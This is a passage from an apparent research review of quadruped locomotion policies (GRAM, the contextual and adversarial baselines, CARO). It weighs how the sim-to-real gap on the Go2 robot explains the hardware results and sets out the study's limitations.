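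Queeney and colleagues attribute the contextual policy's last place to the gap between simulator and robot, and the measured speeds support this explanation. All three policies fell well short of the commanded 1 m/s. The contextual one averaged 0.70 m/s, at which the tracking reward for linear velocity is 69% of its maximum. In simulation, an in-distribution return of 0.94 requires at least 91% of that maximum even with perfect turning, because linear velocity makes up two thirds of the score. Some of this difference may come from the time the robot needs to get up to speed and from the high commanded speed. But both affect all three policies, so neither explains why the contextual one came last.

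If the sim-to-real gap is the cause, the real Go2 was outside the training set even without a load or a tilted floor, because its motors, joints and feet differ from the simulated ones in ways that the training ranges did not cover. The contextual policy had adapted most closely to the simulated robots, so it was the most vulnerable to these differences. Similarly, on the TOCABI humanoid, the policy trained on the narrowest ranges had a 71% higher forward error.

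The simulator thus gave a misleading estimate of how much performance is lost to robustness. In simulation, the adversarial policy lost 0.07 of return in ordinary conditions, but on the real floor it finished 0.55 seconds sooner than the contextual policy. The simulator correctly predicted large effects, such as the contextual policy's failure under a 9 kg load, but misranked policies with similar scores.

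The adversarial policy's caution made it about a second slower than GRAM with a frozen hip and on the uphill slope. The hardware trials used only policies trained on the narrow payload range, so they don't show how a contextual policy would do after training on wider ranges or in a simulator with a better motor model.

Recording GRAM's adaptation weight while the robot walks on a plain floor would directly test the explanation. A weight well below the values from familiar simulated walks would confirm that the real robot is out of distribution. If the weight stayed near 1, the slowness would need another cause. The published weights come from simulated walks.

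### Other robots and other laboratories

The experiment covers one robot and one kind of adversary, and the team that ran it was testing its own method. Five trials per scenario can reveal a large difference in reliability but not a moderate one. The hardware trials did not include domain randomisation or any of GRAM's ablations, so the finding that joint training matters more than the uncertainty module has not yet been confirmed on a real Go2. Queeney and colleagues also walked GRAM outdoors over grass, dirt, wood chips and a storm drain, but without a baseline for comparison.

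*CARO* repeats part of the GRAM experiment on a different quadruped, the Lite3. As in GRAM, the policies trained on flat ground with payloads of −1 to 3 kg and motor strengths of 80% to 120%, and were then tested with heavier loads on slopes, stepping stones and other unfamiliar terrain. The CARO policy, which takes a model-mismatch signal as an extra input, was more robust than a standard policy, a teacher-student policy and an adaptive controller, and it trained without an adversary or a special programme of disturbances. It was not compared with GRAM or with an adversarial policy. It is therefore still unclear how much of GRAM's robustness a better input signal alone could provide.
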